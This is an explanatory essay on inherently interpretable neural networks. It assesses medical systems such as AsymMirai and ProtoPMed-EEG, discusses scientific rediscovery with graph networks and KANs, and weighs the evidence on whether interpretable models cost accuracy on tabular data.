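A healthy mammogram can also help predict whether a woman will develop breast cancer in the next few years. Mirai, a black-box model trained on mammograms from 56,786 patients, does this better than standard risk formulas. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) replaced the images of one breast with mirror images of the other, so that the two sides were identical. Mirai then consistently predicted a low risk, even when the images contained lesions that needed attention. Differences between the breasts are evidently one of its main cues.

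They built a simpler network, AsymMirai, that uses only those differences. It keeps Mirai's type of backbone but replaces the complicated later layers with a short calculation:

1. It compares the backbone's features for the left and right breast at each location.
2. In each of the two standard views, it finds the small window with the largest difference.
3. It averages the two largest differences to get the risk score.

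The window appears as a red box on the mammogram. A radiologist can see where the backbone detected a difference in the tissue but has to work out what that difference is.

Donnelly and colleagues compared the networks on screening mammograms from Emory. The number of patients falls with longer predictions because fewer had enough follow-up.

| Prediction | Patients | AsymMirai (AUC) | Mirai (AUC) |
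|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,314 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 years | 8,408 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 years | 5,419 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Mirai outperformed AsymMirai at every time horizon, and all the differences were statistically significant, although the paper describes the two as performing similarly. AsymMirai had the advantage of having been trained on other patients from Emory, whereas Mirai was developed elsewhere. The study therefore doesn't show how well AsymMirai would do at a new hospital. Mirai has had mixed results in other studies. In *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*, a study of Mexican women, its C-index was only 0.63.

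The two networks' risk scores had a correlation of about 0.7, so differences between the breasts, as AsymMirai measures them, account for roughly half of the variation in Mirai's scores. AsymMirai's red box therefore faithfully explains AsymMirai's own score but is unreliable as a post-hoc explanation of Mirai's.

The box can expose some of AsymMirai's mistakes. In one false alarm, a breast implant was visible on one side and left out of the image on the other. In another, the technician had positioned one breast badly. A radiologist who sees the box over an implant can discount the score. Mirai outputs only a number, so a radiologist could not spot an error this way. But Mirai did not make the implant error, and correctly rated that woman as low-risk. These are selected examples, and Donnelly and colleagues did not test how often radiologists would notice such errors.

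AsymMirai's most striking result came from 183 patients for whom the box stayed in nearly the same place from one examination to the next. In this group, its AUC for three-year risk was 0.92. However, the researchers chose the limit for "nearly the same place" after seeing where accuracy rose, and only five of the 183 patients developed cancer, so the result needs confirmation in new patients.

Both networks were also less accurate for African American patients than for white patients. For three-year risk, AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.63 for African American patients and 0.73 for white patients, while Mirai had 0.69 and 0.77. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to the shared backbone, because African American patients contributed less than 4% of its training data. Making the last steps readable did not remove the problem, and the red boxes would not have revealed it.

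### Eight readers and 100 EEG recordings

The most direct evidence that an interpretable network can help clinicians comes from intensive care, where doctors monitor patients' brain activity with EEG to detect seizures and similar harmful patterns. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes ProtoPMed-EEG, a prototype network that sorts 50-second recordings into six classes: seizures, four other patterns, and everything else. The network has five prototypes for each class and, because many real recordings fall between two classes, one intermediate prototype for each of the 15 pairs of classes.

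The data came from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, and the correct answer was the one most expert raters chose. On average, two raters agreed only 52% of the time. ProtoPMed-EEG had an average AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.89 for SPaRCNet, the black box that supplied its backbone. The interpretable network may have benefited from having more data per recording, since SPaRCNet was designed for 10-second samples. The lead is also less certain than it appears from the reported p-values. When Barnett and colleagues resampled whole patients instead of single recordings, the interpretable network had the higher AUC in only 77% of the resamples.

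On 1,500 recordings from 327 patients at another hospital, Brigham and Women's, the average AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.85. This drop is much smaller than IAIA-BL's on margins, although the labels came from ten experts instead of the original 124 raters.

Eight medical professionals then classified 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the network's help and once without. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, none of them EEG experts. The help was a similar prototype and a bar chart of the network's probability for each class. With it, average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and every participant improved, by 11 to 39 percentage points. Average decision time rose from 25 to 32 seconds.

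Practice is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The three participants who had help in the first session had more practice by the time they worked alone, but they were still 20 points more accurate with help on average. The five who had help in the second session were 27 points more accurate with help on average.

However, the study compared this help only with no help, not with a black box. Participants could have ignored the prototypes and copied the prediction with the tallest bar, which a black box could also have provided. Participants also agreed with one another more often when they had help (62% against 47%), as one would expect if they were following the same predictions. One praised the probabilities, and another wrote that "the AI seemed to struggle the most with coming up with comparable eeg." A study could measure what the prototypes add by giving one group the bar chart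 alone and another the bar chart with prototypes.

The recordings were also easier than usual, because Barnett and colleagues chose ones on which the experts largely agreed. And average accuracy doesn't measure how often participants accepted the network's mistakes. In *HIVE*, the earlier test with bird photographs, lay participants believed more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions.

Barnett and colleagues provide some evidence on whether the network's comparisons were sound. For each test recording, they looked at the ten others that the network treated as most similar. On average, 71% belonged to the same class as the test recording, compared with 65% for the black box. For seizures, the figures were only 31% and 23%. Seizures were among the hardest patterns to detect, but they are also where a doctor who relied on "this EEG looks like that EEG" would most need the comparison to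 work. Barnett and colleagues also acknowledge that the network doesn't show which features made two recordings similar, such as the height of the waves or the distance between peaks.

### FlowXAI and Glyph

Two newer medical systems are transparent in some respects but do not quite fit the definition of an inherently interpretable network. FlowXAI classifies B cell lymphomas, a group of blood cancers, from marker molecules measured on cells in a blood sample. It does not appear to be a neural network. *Self-explaining Artificial Intelligence for the Classification of B cell Non-Hodgkin Lymphoma*, an earlier account of the work, describes using swarm intelligence to find structure in the data without diagnostic labels. The newer version combines a similar search with decision steps that follow doctors' diagnostic priorities, and its developers use a neural network as the baseline.

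FlowXAI was tested on 19,493 blood samples, with training and test samples kept apart, and on a dataset from another diagnostic centre that measured different markers. It performed about as well as the deep learning system, using roughly a hundredth of the training samples. FlowXAI did better on the cases it classified with high confidence, but a fair comparison would also let the deep learning system leave out its least certain cases. The results support transparent methods in general but are not evidence about interpretable neural networks.

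In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) started with large black-box models that had already learned to summarise abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results as lists of numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders, the tool De Santis and colleagues used to find candidate concepts, to rewrite these lists as 4,285 features. They then tested whether each feature predicted any of 141 diseases one to four years later.

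That makes 604,185 combinations, so they accepted an association only if its p-value was below 0.05 divided by that number, about 0.00000008. This left 4,463 associations involving 397 features. Of these associations, 69% held up in other patients from the first site and 74% at a second site. At a third site, where they tested only the features from scans and reports, 55% held up. For example, a feature that Glyph labelled as liver cirrhosis and enlarged veins predicted later liver cancer in all four groups of patients. An increase of one standard deviation in the feature multiplied the odds by 1.64 to 2.55.

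A doctor can see how strongly a feature is linked to a disease, but the models that produce the numbers remain black boxes. Glyph is a post-hoc method because it extracts and names the features afterwards, although its features could be inputs to a readable final layer, as in a post-hoc concept bottleneck. The replications are good evidence that the features predict disease in other patients. They are weaker evidence that the names are accurate, because a feature named "cirrhosis" can reliably predict liver cancer even if it measures something slightly different.

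### Prospective evidence

The studies of IAIA-BL, AsymMirai, ProtoPMed-EEG, FlowXAI and Glyph all used stored data, as did the tomosynthesis study, and no patient's care depended on the results. A prospective trial would follow patients whose doctors use the system and compare outcomes such as missed cancers, unnecessary biopsies or untreated seizures. Borra and colleagues cite MASAI, on breast cancer screening, and NELSON, on lung cancer screening, as examples of prospective trials in cancer imaging. Neither tested any of these six systems.

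To show that interpretability itself helps, a trial would need at least two groups of clinicians, one with an interpretable network and one with an equally accurate black box. The EEG study suggests such a trial is feasible, since eight people and 100 recordings were enough to detect a gain of 24 points over no help. But the additional benefit of an explanation is probably much smaller, so detecting it would take many more participants.

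Some developers do not present their systems as ready for patients. Moffett and colleagues write that IAIA-BL must generalise better before its predictions are acceptable for clinical use. Philipps-University Marburg offers FlowXAI to medical professionals through its website *PLAIT*, but states that the site is not intended for diagnostic procedures. The studies do not establish whether a regulator has cleared any inherently interpretable network for medical use, and clearance alone would not show that clinicians make better decisions with one.

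## What counts as a scientific discovery made with such a network

A hospital can benefit from an accurate network even if nobody learns anything new about the disease. But scientists often build readable networks to find out how something works. Reading the network correctly is not enough for that, because the network may not match how the thing actually works.

Suppose a network trained on balls dropped from a height of two metres turns out to compute $s = 4.9t^2$, where $s$ is the distance fallen in metres and $t$ is the time in seconds. The formula describes the network perfectly. For a fall of ten seconds it gives 490 metres, but a skydiver falls much less than that in ten seconds because of air resistance, which barely slows a ball over two metres.

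*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) argues that readable models let scientists check whether predictions depend on meaningful patterns or on artefacts in the data. Dillavou explains in *Harnessing Machine Learning to Guide Scientific Understanding* (2024) that people judge both theories and machine-learning models by how well they predict new situations, but a theory must also agree with known physical laws and explain why something happens.

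High accuracy doesn't provide that explanation. In *Discovering interpretable models of scientific image data with deep learning*, Soelistyo and Lowe (2024) classified the states of cells in microscope images, a well-studied test problem. Their very simple models reached about 98% of the accuracy of black boxes (for example, about 93% if a black box reached 95%). The models therefore sort the images well, but their accuracy can't show whether the features they use cause a cell to change state or merely accompany the change.

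Results of this kind fall into four grades:

- *Recovery*: researchers generate data from a formula, and the network finds that formula.
- *Rediscovery*: the network finds a law that scientists already know, in data that nobody generated from it.
- *Proposal*: the network leads researchers to a relation that nobody had described.
- *Confirmation*: evidence that played no part in finding the new relation supports it, preferably evidence from another group.

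### Recovering planted force laws

*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) trained a graph network to predict the accelerations of simulated particles that attract or repel one another. For each pair of particles, a message function turns their properties and positions into a list of numbers, called the message. The network adds up the messages that reach a particle, and a node function turns the sum into an acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, with forces in place of messages.

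A force in a plane has two components, but a message can contain 100 numbers. To make the messages resemble forces, the researchers either limited them to two numbers or penalised their size during training. For two dimensions, the table shows how well a weighted sum of the true force components matched the main message components ($R^2$, where 1 is a perfect match).

| Planted force | 100 numbers | Two numbers | 100 numbers with a penalty |
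|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Inverse-square attraction | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

Without a restriction, the messages were almost unrelated to the forces. The penalty fixed this for springs and attraction but failed completely for charges, even though networks with the penalty made the best predictions in most tests.

Cranmer and colleagues then used symbolic regression to find a formula for the message function. For inverse-square attraction in three dimensions, one result was

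$$\frac{0.021\,\Delta x\, m_2 - 0.077\,\Delta y\, m_2}{r^3}$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the distances between the particles along two axes, $r$ is the total distance and $m_2$ is the mass of the other particle. This is the planted law, measured along a slanted axis that the network happened to choose. The particle's own mass is missing because it cancels out when a force becomes an acceleration. A physicist can see all this quickly, but someone who had never heard of gravity might wonder what 0.021 and 0.077 mean.

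Splitting the network into parts also makes the search feasible. If the message function and the node function each have a billion candidate formulas, a joint search must consider $10^{18}$ pairs, while two separate searches take two billion trials. In the last step, Cranmer and colleagues replace the trained functions with the formulas and refit the constants, so the formulas become the model rather than a post-hoc explanation of it.

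### KANs on textbook physics

*KAN 2.0*, published in *Physical Review X* in 2025, contains several more recoveries. One concerns conserved quantities, such as energy, which stay constant as a system moves. The researchers supplied the equations of motion and trained a KAN to output a conserved quantity $H$. For a weight on a spring, in suitable units, the position $x$ changes at the rate $p$ (the momentum) and $p$ changes at the rate $-x$, so the energy $H = \frac{1}{2}(x^2 + p^2)$ changes at the rate $xp - px = 0$. For a weight that can move in two directions, training with three random seeds gave three correct answers: the energy in each direction and the angular momentum.

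Another test was a constitutive law, which relates the deformation of a material to the stress inside it. The researchers generated data from a standard law for rubber-like materials, in which one component of the stress is

$$0.28\,\log D + 0.42\,(a^2 + b^2 + c^2 - 1)$$

A table of nine numbers describes the deformation. Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the numbers in the table's first row, and $D$ is its determinant, which measures the change in volume. The researchers began with a simpler law that holds for small deformations, and training reduced its error only from 0.01 to 0.006. They then added the determinant as an input, and the error fell to 0.0002. After that, the program found the exact formula.

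For a second stress component, however, starting from the simple law led the KAN to a wrong formula, with an error of 0.007. A KAN that started from random values found the right one. *KAN 2.0* acknowledges that prior knowledge skews such tests, and presents the software mainly as a way for scientists to try out their guesses.

IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics that supported the work, goes further and says *KAN 2.0* automates the rediscovery of conserved quantities and symmetries directly from observational data. "Observational" is misleading, because the conserved quantities came from known equations and the stress data were synthetic. *Advancing Physical Understanding with Interpretable Machine Learning*, an American Physical Society commentary reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, welcomes the method but calls the first tests toy experiments with known answers. It looks forward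 to the method's use on problems where nobody knows the law.

In the original KAN paper, Liu and colleagues also studied Anderson localisation, in which disorder in a material traps waves such as electrons. They looked for the boundary between trapped and freely moving waves in models where physicists had already worked it out, so this is also a recovery of a known result.

### Rediscovering gravity

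In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) applied the graph-network method to the solar system. They used the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at 30-minute intervals, taken from NASA's Horizons service. They trained the network on 30 years of data and tested it on the next three.

The network had one adjustable number per body, which played the role of its mass. Its predicted orbits began to drift after several months. Symbolic regression then tried more than a hundred million formulas for the force between two bodies. The one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's:

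$$\vec{F} = -\frac{G M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\vec{r}$$

The equation extracted from the network predicted the orbits better than the network did. When Lemos and colleagues put the equation into the network and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The remaining errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect any others. Venus, for example, has no moon, so its mass has little effect on the data.

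Lemos and colleagues supplied a good deal of physics themselves. They built in Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and his third (every force has an equal and opposite reaction). They also rotated the data at random so that no direction was special, and gave the formula search the distance between the bodies as an input. They acknowledge that the rediscovery was possible only with such assumptions.

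The data are also less raw than the paper suggests. Horizons is an ephemeris service that calculates positions from a gravitational model fitted to observations, so the law of gravity was already used to produce the network's training data. This puts the study somewhere between recovery and rediscovery, although inferring 30 masses along with the law is harder than finding a formula from complete data.

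### Knots

Mathematics provides a cleaner rediscovery, because nobody has to measure or simulate anything. A knot invariant is a quantity that stays the same however one bends or stretches the knot. In 2021, researchers at DeepMind trained an ordinary network to predict an algebraic invariant, the signature, from geometric ones. A post-hoc method indicated which inputs mattered most, and mathematicians helped turn this result into a new theorem.

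Liu and colleagues repeated the task with a KAN that had only one node between its 17 inputs and its output layer. It had about 200 parameters and predicted the signature correctly for 81.6% of test knots, compared with about 300,000 parameters and 78% for DeepMind's network. The plotted curves clearly showed that three inputs mattered most, the same three that DeepMind had identified. A KAN with only those three inputs reached 78.2%.

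They then looked for relations among all 18 quantities without specifying which one to predict. The 200 networks they trained fell into three groups. One group recovered DeepMind's relation. Another showed that a certain volume is the product of two lengths, which is true by definition. The third linked the length of the shortest loop to another measure of size, and mathematicians already knew an inequality between those two. Liu and colleagues rightly put the word "new" in quotation marks when they describe these relations.

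The KAN is much easier to read than DeepMind's black-box network, but DeepMind's is the one that contributed to a new theorem. A network evidently doesn't have to be interpretable by construction to help with a discovery.

### A new formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues also tried their method on a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos. The task was to predict how much denser than average the universe is around a halo, based on the properties of nearby halos. The data came from a simulation with 215,854 halos.

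The network's messages had only one informative component, and symbolic regression turned it into

$$\hat{\delta}_i = C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3 M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{C_4 + M_j}{C_5 + (C_6\, r_{ij})^{C_7}}$$

where $\hat{\delta}_i$ is the predicted excess density at halo $i$, $M$ is a halo's mass, $r_{ij}$ is the distance between two halos, and $C_1$ to $C_7$ are fitted constants. A neighbour counts for more if it is heavy and close. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that the researchers had designed by hand and 0.421 for always guessing the same value. The hand-made formula had only three constants, so it was a fairly weak rival.

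This result is a proposal, though Cranmer and colleagues call it "a new law for cosmological dark matter", which seems too strong. The simulation is built on the known laws of gravity, so the formula is a quicker way to get the simulation's results, not a new principle of nature. Part of the formula is also nearly true by definition, because the density around a halo includes the matter in its neighbours. They left the less obvious parts, such as the role of the halo's own mass, for a later study.

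One check tested the formula on data not used to find it. They hid the densest 20% of halos and repeated the whole procedure, which produced an equation of the same form. Its error rose from 0.081 on the visible halos to 0.089 on the hidden ones, while the network's error rose from 0.063 to 0.142. This is good evidence that the formula captures a regularity in the simulation, but it can't show that real halos behave the same way.

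### A missing term in a wave equation

Work by Jonathan Colen, Vincenzo Vitelli and their colleagues, which Dillavou describes, comes closer to confirmation. They studied water droplets moving in single file through a narrow channel filled with another fluid. The droplets bunch up and form a shock front. Physicists had modelled this with Burgers' equation, which missed important parts of the behaviour.

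The researchers trained a model with three parts:

1. A neural network turns the density of droplets along the channel into another quantity, which has no obvious physical meaning.
2. A function restricted to linear operations moves this quantity forward in time.
3. Another network turns the result back into a density.

Only the middle part is readable. A separate program approximated that part with a five-term equation. One term represented dispersion, in which waves of different frequencies travel at different speeds. Burgers' equation has no such term, and adding one improved its description of the shock front.

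The prediction error was slightly higher than that of other machine-learning models, so accuracy alone would not have favoured the new equation. The stronger argument came from theory. Colen, Vitelli and colleagues worked out how individual droplets push on one another through the fluid, and derived the dispersion term from the fact that these pushes are not equal and opposite. The derivation did not rely on the trained network, but the same team produced it knowing which term they wanted to explain, so measurements by another laboratory would still add evidence.

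Similarly, the laboratory work on *MDM4* supports that gene's role in prostate cancer, but not the rest of P-NET.

### Different formulas for the same data

A readable formula that fits the data well may still describe the wrong mechanism, because other formulas may fit equally well. In the solar-system study, a longer formula predicted the orbits just as accurately as Newton's, and the program selected Newton's because it was simpler. Conserved quantities have a milder version of this problem. If $H$ stays constant, so do $H^2$ and every other function of $H$, and the data give no reason to choose one over another.

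In a more troubling example from *KAN 2.0*, a KAN learned the Lagrangian of a particle moving close to the speed of light. A Lagrangian is a function from which one can derive the equations of motion. The intended answer for the part that depends on speed was the kinetic energy, $1/\sqrt{1-v^2} - 1$, where $v$ is the speed as a fraction of the speed of light. But a plain square root fitted the learned curve slightly better than an inverse square root. *KAN 2.0* rejects the plain square root because kinetic energy must grow without limit as $v$ approaches 1.

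That reasoning is questionable. In textbook relativity, the speed-dependent part of the Lagrangian is $-\sqrt{1-v^2}$, not the kinetic energy, and it contains a plain square root and stays finite. A physicist who relied on the textbook would have kept the function that the paper rejected. In both cases, the physicist chooses based on expectations rather than the fit. The right choice here depends on the equations that generated the data, which nobody could look up in a real study.

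### The choice of variables

Researchers also decide which quantities a formula can contain. In the test with the rubber-like material, the exact law appeared only after someone supplied the determinant. This is a reasonable way to work, but it means that person contributed a large part of the discovery.

In the dark-matter study, Cranmer and colleagues repeated their analysis without giving the network an important variable, the masses of the halos, because astronomers can observe velocities more directly. The new formula was much like the old one, but used the relative speed of two halos in place of the neighbour's mass. Its error was 0.120, about the same as the hand-made formula's.

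Speed probably serves as a proxy for mass, because heavier halos pull harder and matter falls towards them faster. Cranmer and colleagues could recognise the substitution because they had both formulas. A researcher with only the second one might have concluded that the speed of halos determines the density around them. The formula would have been short, readable and reasonably accurate, with no sign that a variable was missing.

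### Testing a readable hypothesis

Defenders of readable models can reply that a hypothesis doesn't have to be right to be useful, as long as somebody can test it. Lemos and colleagues make a modest version of this argument when they treat the formulas from their program as a shortlist for scientists to examine in further experiments.

Scientists can also test a black box on new data, but formulas show them where to look. In the fast-particle example, $1/\sqrt{1-v^2} - 1$ and $1 - \sqrt{1-v^2}$ are nearly equal at $v = 0.3$ (0.048 and 0.046) but far apart at $v = 0.9$ (1.29 and 0.56). Anyone who has both formulas can see that measuring slow particles won't show which one is right, but measuring fast ones probably will. Two black boxes might also disagree at high speed, but a physicist would have to search for the disagreement.

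Scientists can also relate formulas to existing theory. Because the extra term had a known meaning, Colen, Vitelli and colleagues could ask what would cause dispersion in a line of droplets, a question nobody could have asked about a million weights.

This reply addresses the problem of competing formulas better than the problem of missing variables. A test can distinguish between two formulas only if someone has written both down. The dark-matter formula based on speed would pass many tests in which speed and mass rise together. To expose its flaw, an astronomer would have to suspect that mass was the real cause and then look for halos that move fast for some other reason.

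## Whether interpretability costs accuracy

The equation for droplets in a channel was slightly less accurate than other machine-learning models, but that hardly mattered to physicists who wanted to know what Burgers' equation was missing. In a hospital, a small loss of accuracy can mean missed diagnoses. Rudin's argument against black boxes therefore depends on its third premise, that an equally accurate interpretable model usually exists.

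Rudin argues only that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. For tables with meaningful columns, she says that complex and simple methods often do about equally well after proper data preparation. For images, she claims that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues went further and wrote that many interpretable techniques sacrifice no accuracy even on the hardest image benchmarks. They cite, among other papers, the original studies of ProtoPNet and concept bottlenecks. But on bird images, ProtoPNet was less accurate than an ordinary network for most of the backbones tested, and so was every concept bottleneck in the original study.

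### Three different gaps

People who disagree about the cost of interpretability may be comparing different things:

- *The gap with the same ingredients.* Both models get the same data, backbone and tuning effort, so the difference is the cost of the interpretable form itself.
- *The gap to the best system available.* This is what a hospital gives up if it chooses the interpretable model over anything else it could use.
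- *The gap on data from elsewhere.* Both models face patients or photographs from a source that supplied none of their training data.

The accuracy gap depends on which ordinary network is used as the baseline. ProtoPNet with a DenseNet-121 backbone was 0.3 points less accurate on birds than an ordinary DenseNet-121, but 2.1 points less accurate than the best ordinary network in the same comparison.

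Rudin's more basic objection is that such comparisons hold the data fixed. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables from as far back as the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models let the team correct the data and drop false assumptions about where it came from, which she reports improved predictions significantly. The pneumonia model's heart rate curve exposed a coding problem in the same way. But once a readable model has revealed an error, a team can also train a black box on the corrected data, so the New York example is better evidence for using interpretable models during development than as the final product.

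### A large set of good models

The theoretical case for the premise starts from the Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given class that are nearly as good as the best one. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define it as

$$R = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta\}$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models, $\hat{L}(f)$ is the share of training cases that model $f$ gets wrong, $\hat{f}$ is the model with the fewest errors, and $\theta$ is a margin. If the best model is wrong in 15% of cases and $\theta$ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong in at most 16%.

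According to *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), a large Rashomon set guarantees, under suitable assumptions, that a simpler model of similar accuracy exists. For example, suppose a lender's model has a single weight and counts as simple if that weight is a whole number. If all weights from 1.6 to 2.8 give nearly the best accuracy, one of them must be a whole number, here 2, because any range at least 1 wide contains one. A narrower range might not, as with 2.2 to 2.7.

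*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) applies this reasoning to whole functions, using balls instead of intervals. If every complicated function has a simple one within distance $r$, then any ball of radius $r$ that fits inside the Rashomon set contains a simple model. If four separate balls fit, the set contains at least four simple models.

### How noise enlarges the set

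Semenova and colleagues argue that Rashomon sets tend to be large where outcomes are noisy. Whether a released prisoner is arrested within two years depends partly on chance events, such as finding a job, that no questionnaire could record in advance.

Suppose a model's error rate is $L$, and noise then flips each yes-or-no label with probability $\rho$. The new error rate is

$$L_\rho = \rho + (1 - 2\rho)L$$

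With $\rho = 0.2$, a complicated model's error rises from 10% to 26%, and a simple model's error rises from 15% to 29%. The gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 3, so with a margin of 4 points, the simple model is now in the Rashomon set.

Noise also makes it harder to tell a good model from a lucky one. The variance of the error on a single case is $L(1-L)$, which rises from 0.09 to 0.19 for the complicated model. Semenova and colleagues prove that label noise increases this variance, and then use it to limit how far a good model's true error can exceed its error on the $n$ training cases:

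$$L(f) - \hat{L}(f) \le \frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}}$$

Here $|R|$ is the number of models whose true error is close to the best, $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance among them, and the limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. If $\sigma^2$ rises from 0.09 to 0.19, the second term grows by almost half.

These results are part of a four-step path from noise to simple models:

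1. Noise in the outcomes increases the variance of the error.
2. Models that fit the training data then do worse on new data.
3. An analyst notices this during cross-validation and switches to a simpler class, such as decision trees with fewer levels.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of all the models is close to the best one, so an even simpler good model is likely to exist.

When Semenova and colleagues added noise to the labels of four real datasets, cross-validation did select shallower trees. They demonstrate the fourth step on 19 datasets and prove it for decision trees under further assumptions. They cite estimates that 8% to 38.5% of labels in real datasets are noisy, so the 20% in the example is not extreme.

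The theory makes Rudin's premise plausible for noisy tabular data, but a model in the Rashomon set may not be useful. If the set allows a margin of 5 percentage points in accuracy, it could include a rule that treats every borrower as low-risk, which is 95% accurate when 5% of borrowers default. A small margin, or a measure such as AUC, would exclude this rule. The theory also shows only that a simple model exists, so researchers still have to find it.

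### Why images and text are harder

According to the 2025 essay on Breiman, the argument holds only if there is enough noise and simple functions can approximate complicated ones well enough. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a case that violates the first condition, in which a complicated function determines every label without noise. Photographs of birds come close to this, since a clear picture of a woodpecker leaves little doubt about the species, but the function from pixels to species is complicated. Much computer code is similar. For example, an opening quotation mark determines which closing mark is correct.

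Medical images are often noisier. The experts who labelled EEG recordings for ProtoPMed-EEG agreed only about half the time, and nobody can be sure from a healthy mammogram who will develop cancer. The first condition may well hold for such data, but the second is still a problem because no short formula or set of curves over raw pixels closely approximates a deep network. Even for five-year cancer risk, which is very noisy, the simplified network AsymMirai had an AUC 0.05 lower than that of the black box Mirai.

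A backbone partly avoids this difficulty by turning the image into a list of features, which the last layers can treat like the columns of a table, so the argument may apply to those layers. For example, Donnelly and colleagues computed Rashomon sets for prototype networks, with only the final weights varying. But an accurate and readable last layer for a given backbone doesn't show that a network readable from pixels to output could be equally accurate.

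### Additive models against black boxes

Most of the direct evidence on tabular data concerns additive models. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), an early comparison, tested nine ways of fitting them on ten datasets and found that the best were about as accurate as "full complexity" models. But the only full-complexity models were random forests and boosted trees limited to three levels. A three-level tree can combine at most three inputs along any path, so the boosted trees were not much more flexible than an additive model with terms for pairs of inputs.

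In a larger comparison, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024; journal version 2026), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues tested seven kinds of additive model against seven other common methods on twenty tabular datasets. They tuned all of them extensively, with about 245 training runs for each method on each dataset, or 68,500 in total. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data. This is good evidence against the view that a readable model must always be less accurate, though it is compatible with a small average gap or a large gap on a few datasets.

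*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) collected results from 143 papers that had tested both kinds of model on the same data, covering 430 real datasets. The original researchers judged the neural network better on 27% of datasets, the additive model better on 19%, and the two tied on 9%. They gave no clear verdict on the rest, often because their paper was mainly about a third method.

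Doohan and colleagues therefore compared the reported scores themselves, using the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' remaining errors. For AUC, this is

$$\log\frac{1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{additive}}}{1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{network}}}$$

If an additive model has an AUC of 0.80 and a network has 0.84, the log ratio of their shortfalls from a perfect AUC of 1 is log(0.20/0.16) ≈ 0.22, and a positive value means the network did better. Across the studies, neither type of model had a consistent advantage on any of the three most common measures. Additive models did better on small datasets until about 2017, and networks did slightly better on large ones until about 2015, but neither difference was significant in later studies.

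However, most of the networks in these papers were tiny. The median table had seven inputs. Among the papers that described their networks fully enough to count the parameters, the median was 21, excluding the input layer, and a network that small is barely a black box. The review is strong evidence that additive models can replace small networks on small tables, but only weak evidence about anything larger.

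Some tabular data needs a model that goes beyond single-input curves and pairwise interactions. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models are readable but lose accuracy where combinations of many inputs dominate, although they remain competitive on tabular data in general, particularly on small datasets. The drug example, in which a complication depends only on a combination of inputs, is an extreme case.

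### How additive models rank today

*TabArena* is a public benchmark that its maintainers keep updating with new models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) launched it with 16 models and 51 datasets. One of the models is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a modern additive model that uses boosted trees and includes terms for pairs of features. For nearly every model, they tried the default settings and up to 200 random alternatives, often from ranges that the model's developers supplied.

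The ranking uses Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means that a model should beat the other on 91% of datasets. A random forest with default settings is set at 1,000 points. In one version of the ranking, EBM has 1,292 points and the top model has 1,569, so EBM should beat the default random forest on about 84% of datasets and lose to the top model on about 83%.

This is the most direct evidence that a readable model is usually not the most accurate one available for tabular data. It doesn't show how much less accurate readable models are, because Elo ratings ignore the size of each win. A lead of 0.001 in AUC counts as much as a lead of 0.1. The combined rating also mixes different kinds of tasks. *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind claims to have the best method, separately analyses the benchmark's 30 yes-or-no tasks, 8 tasks with more than two classes and 13 numerical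 predictions.

The best scores in TabArena generally come from averaging many versions of a model with different settings. This makes a black box even harder to follow, and it can also make an EBM lose its additive structure. Averaging the log-odds of several additive models gives another additive model, but averaging their probabilities does not. A hospital that wants to read an EBM's curves should therefore check that the reported accuracy is for a model that still has them.

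### Tabular foundation models

The strongest new rivals on small tables are tabular foundation models, which are trained in advance on many other tables. The best-known is TabPFN, a transformer trained largely on artificial tables. A lender, for example, gives it past applications with their outcomes, together with a new application, and it outputs a probability without adjusting its weights. Each prediction depends on every past application through many layers of attention, so the lender has no curve or rule to read.

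Early versions worked only on small tables. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) reports that TabPFN v2 outperformed all previous methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows, and that TabPFN 3 can handle a million rows. The technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) already lists more competitors, including Google's TabFM from June.

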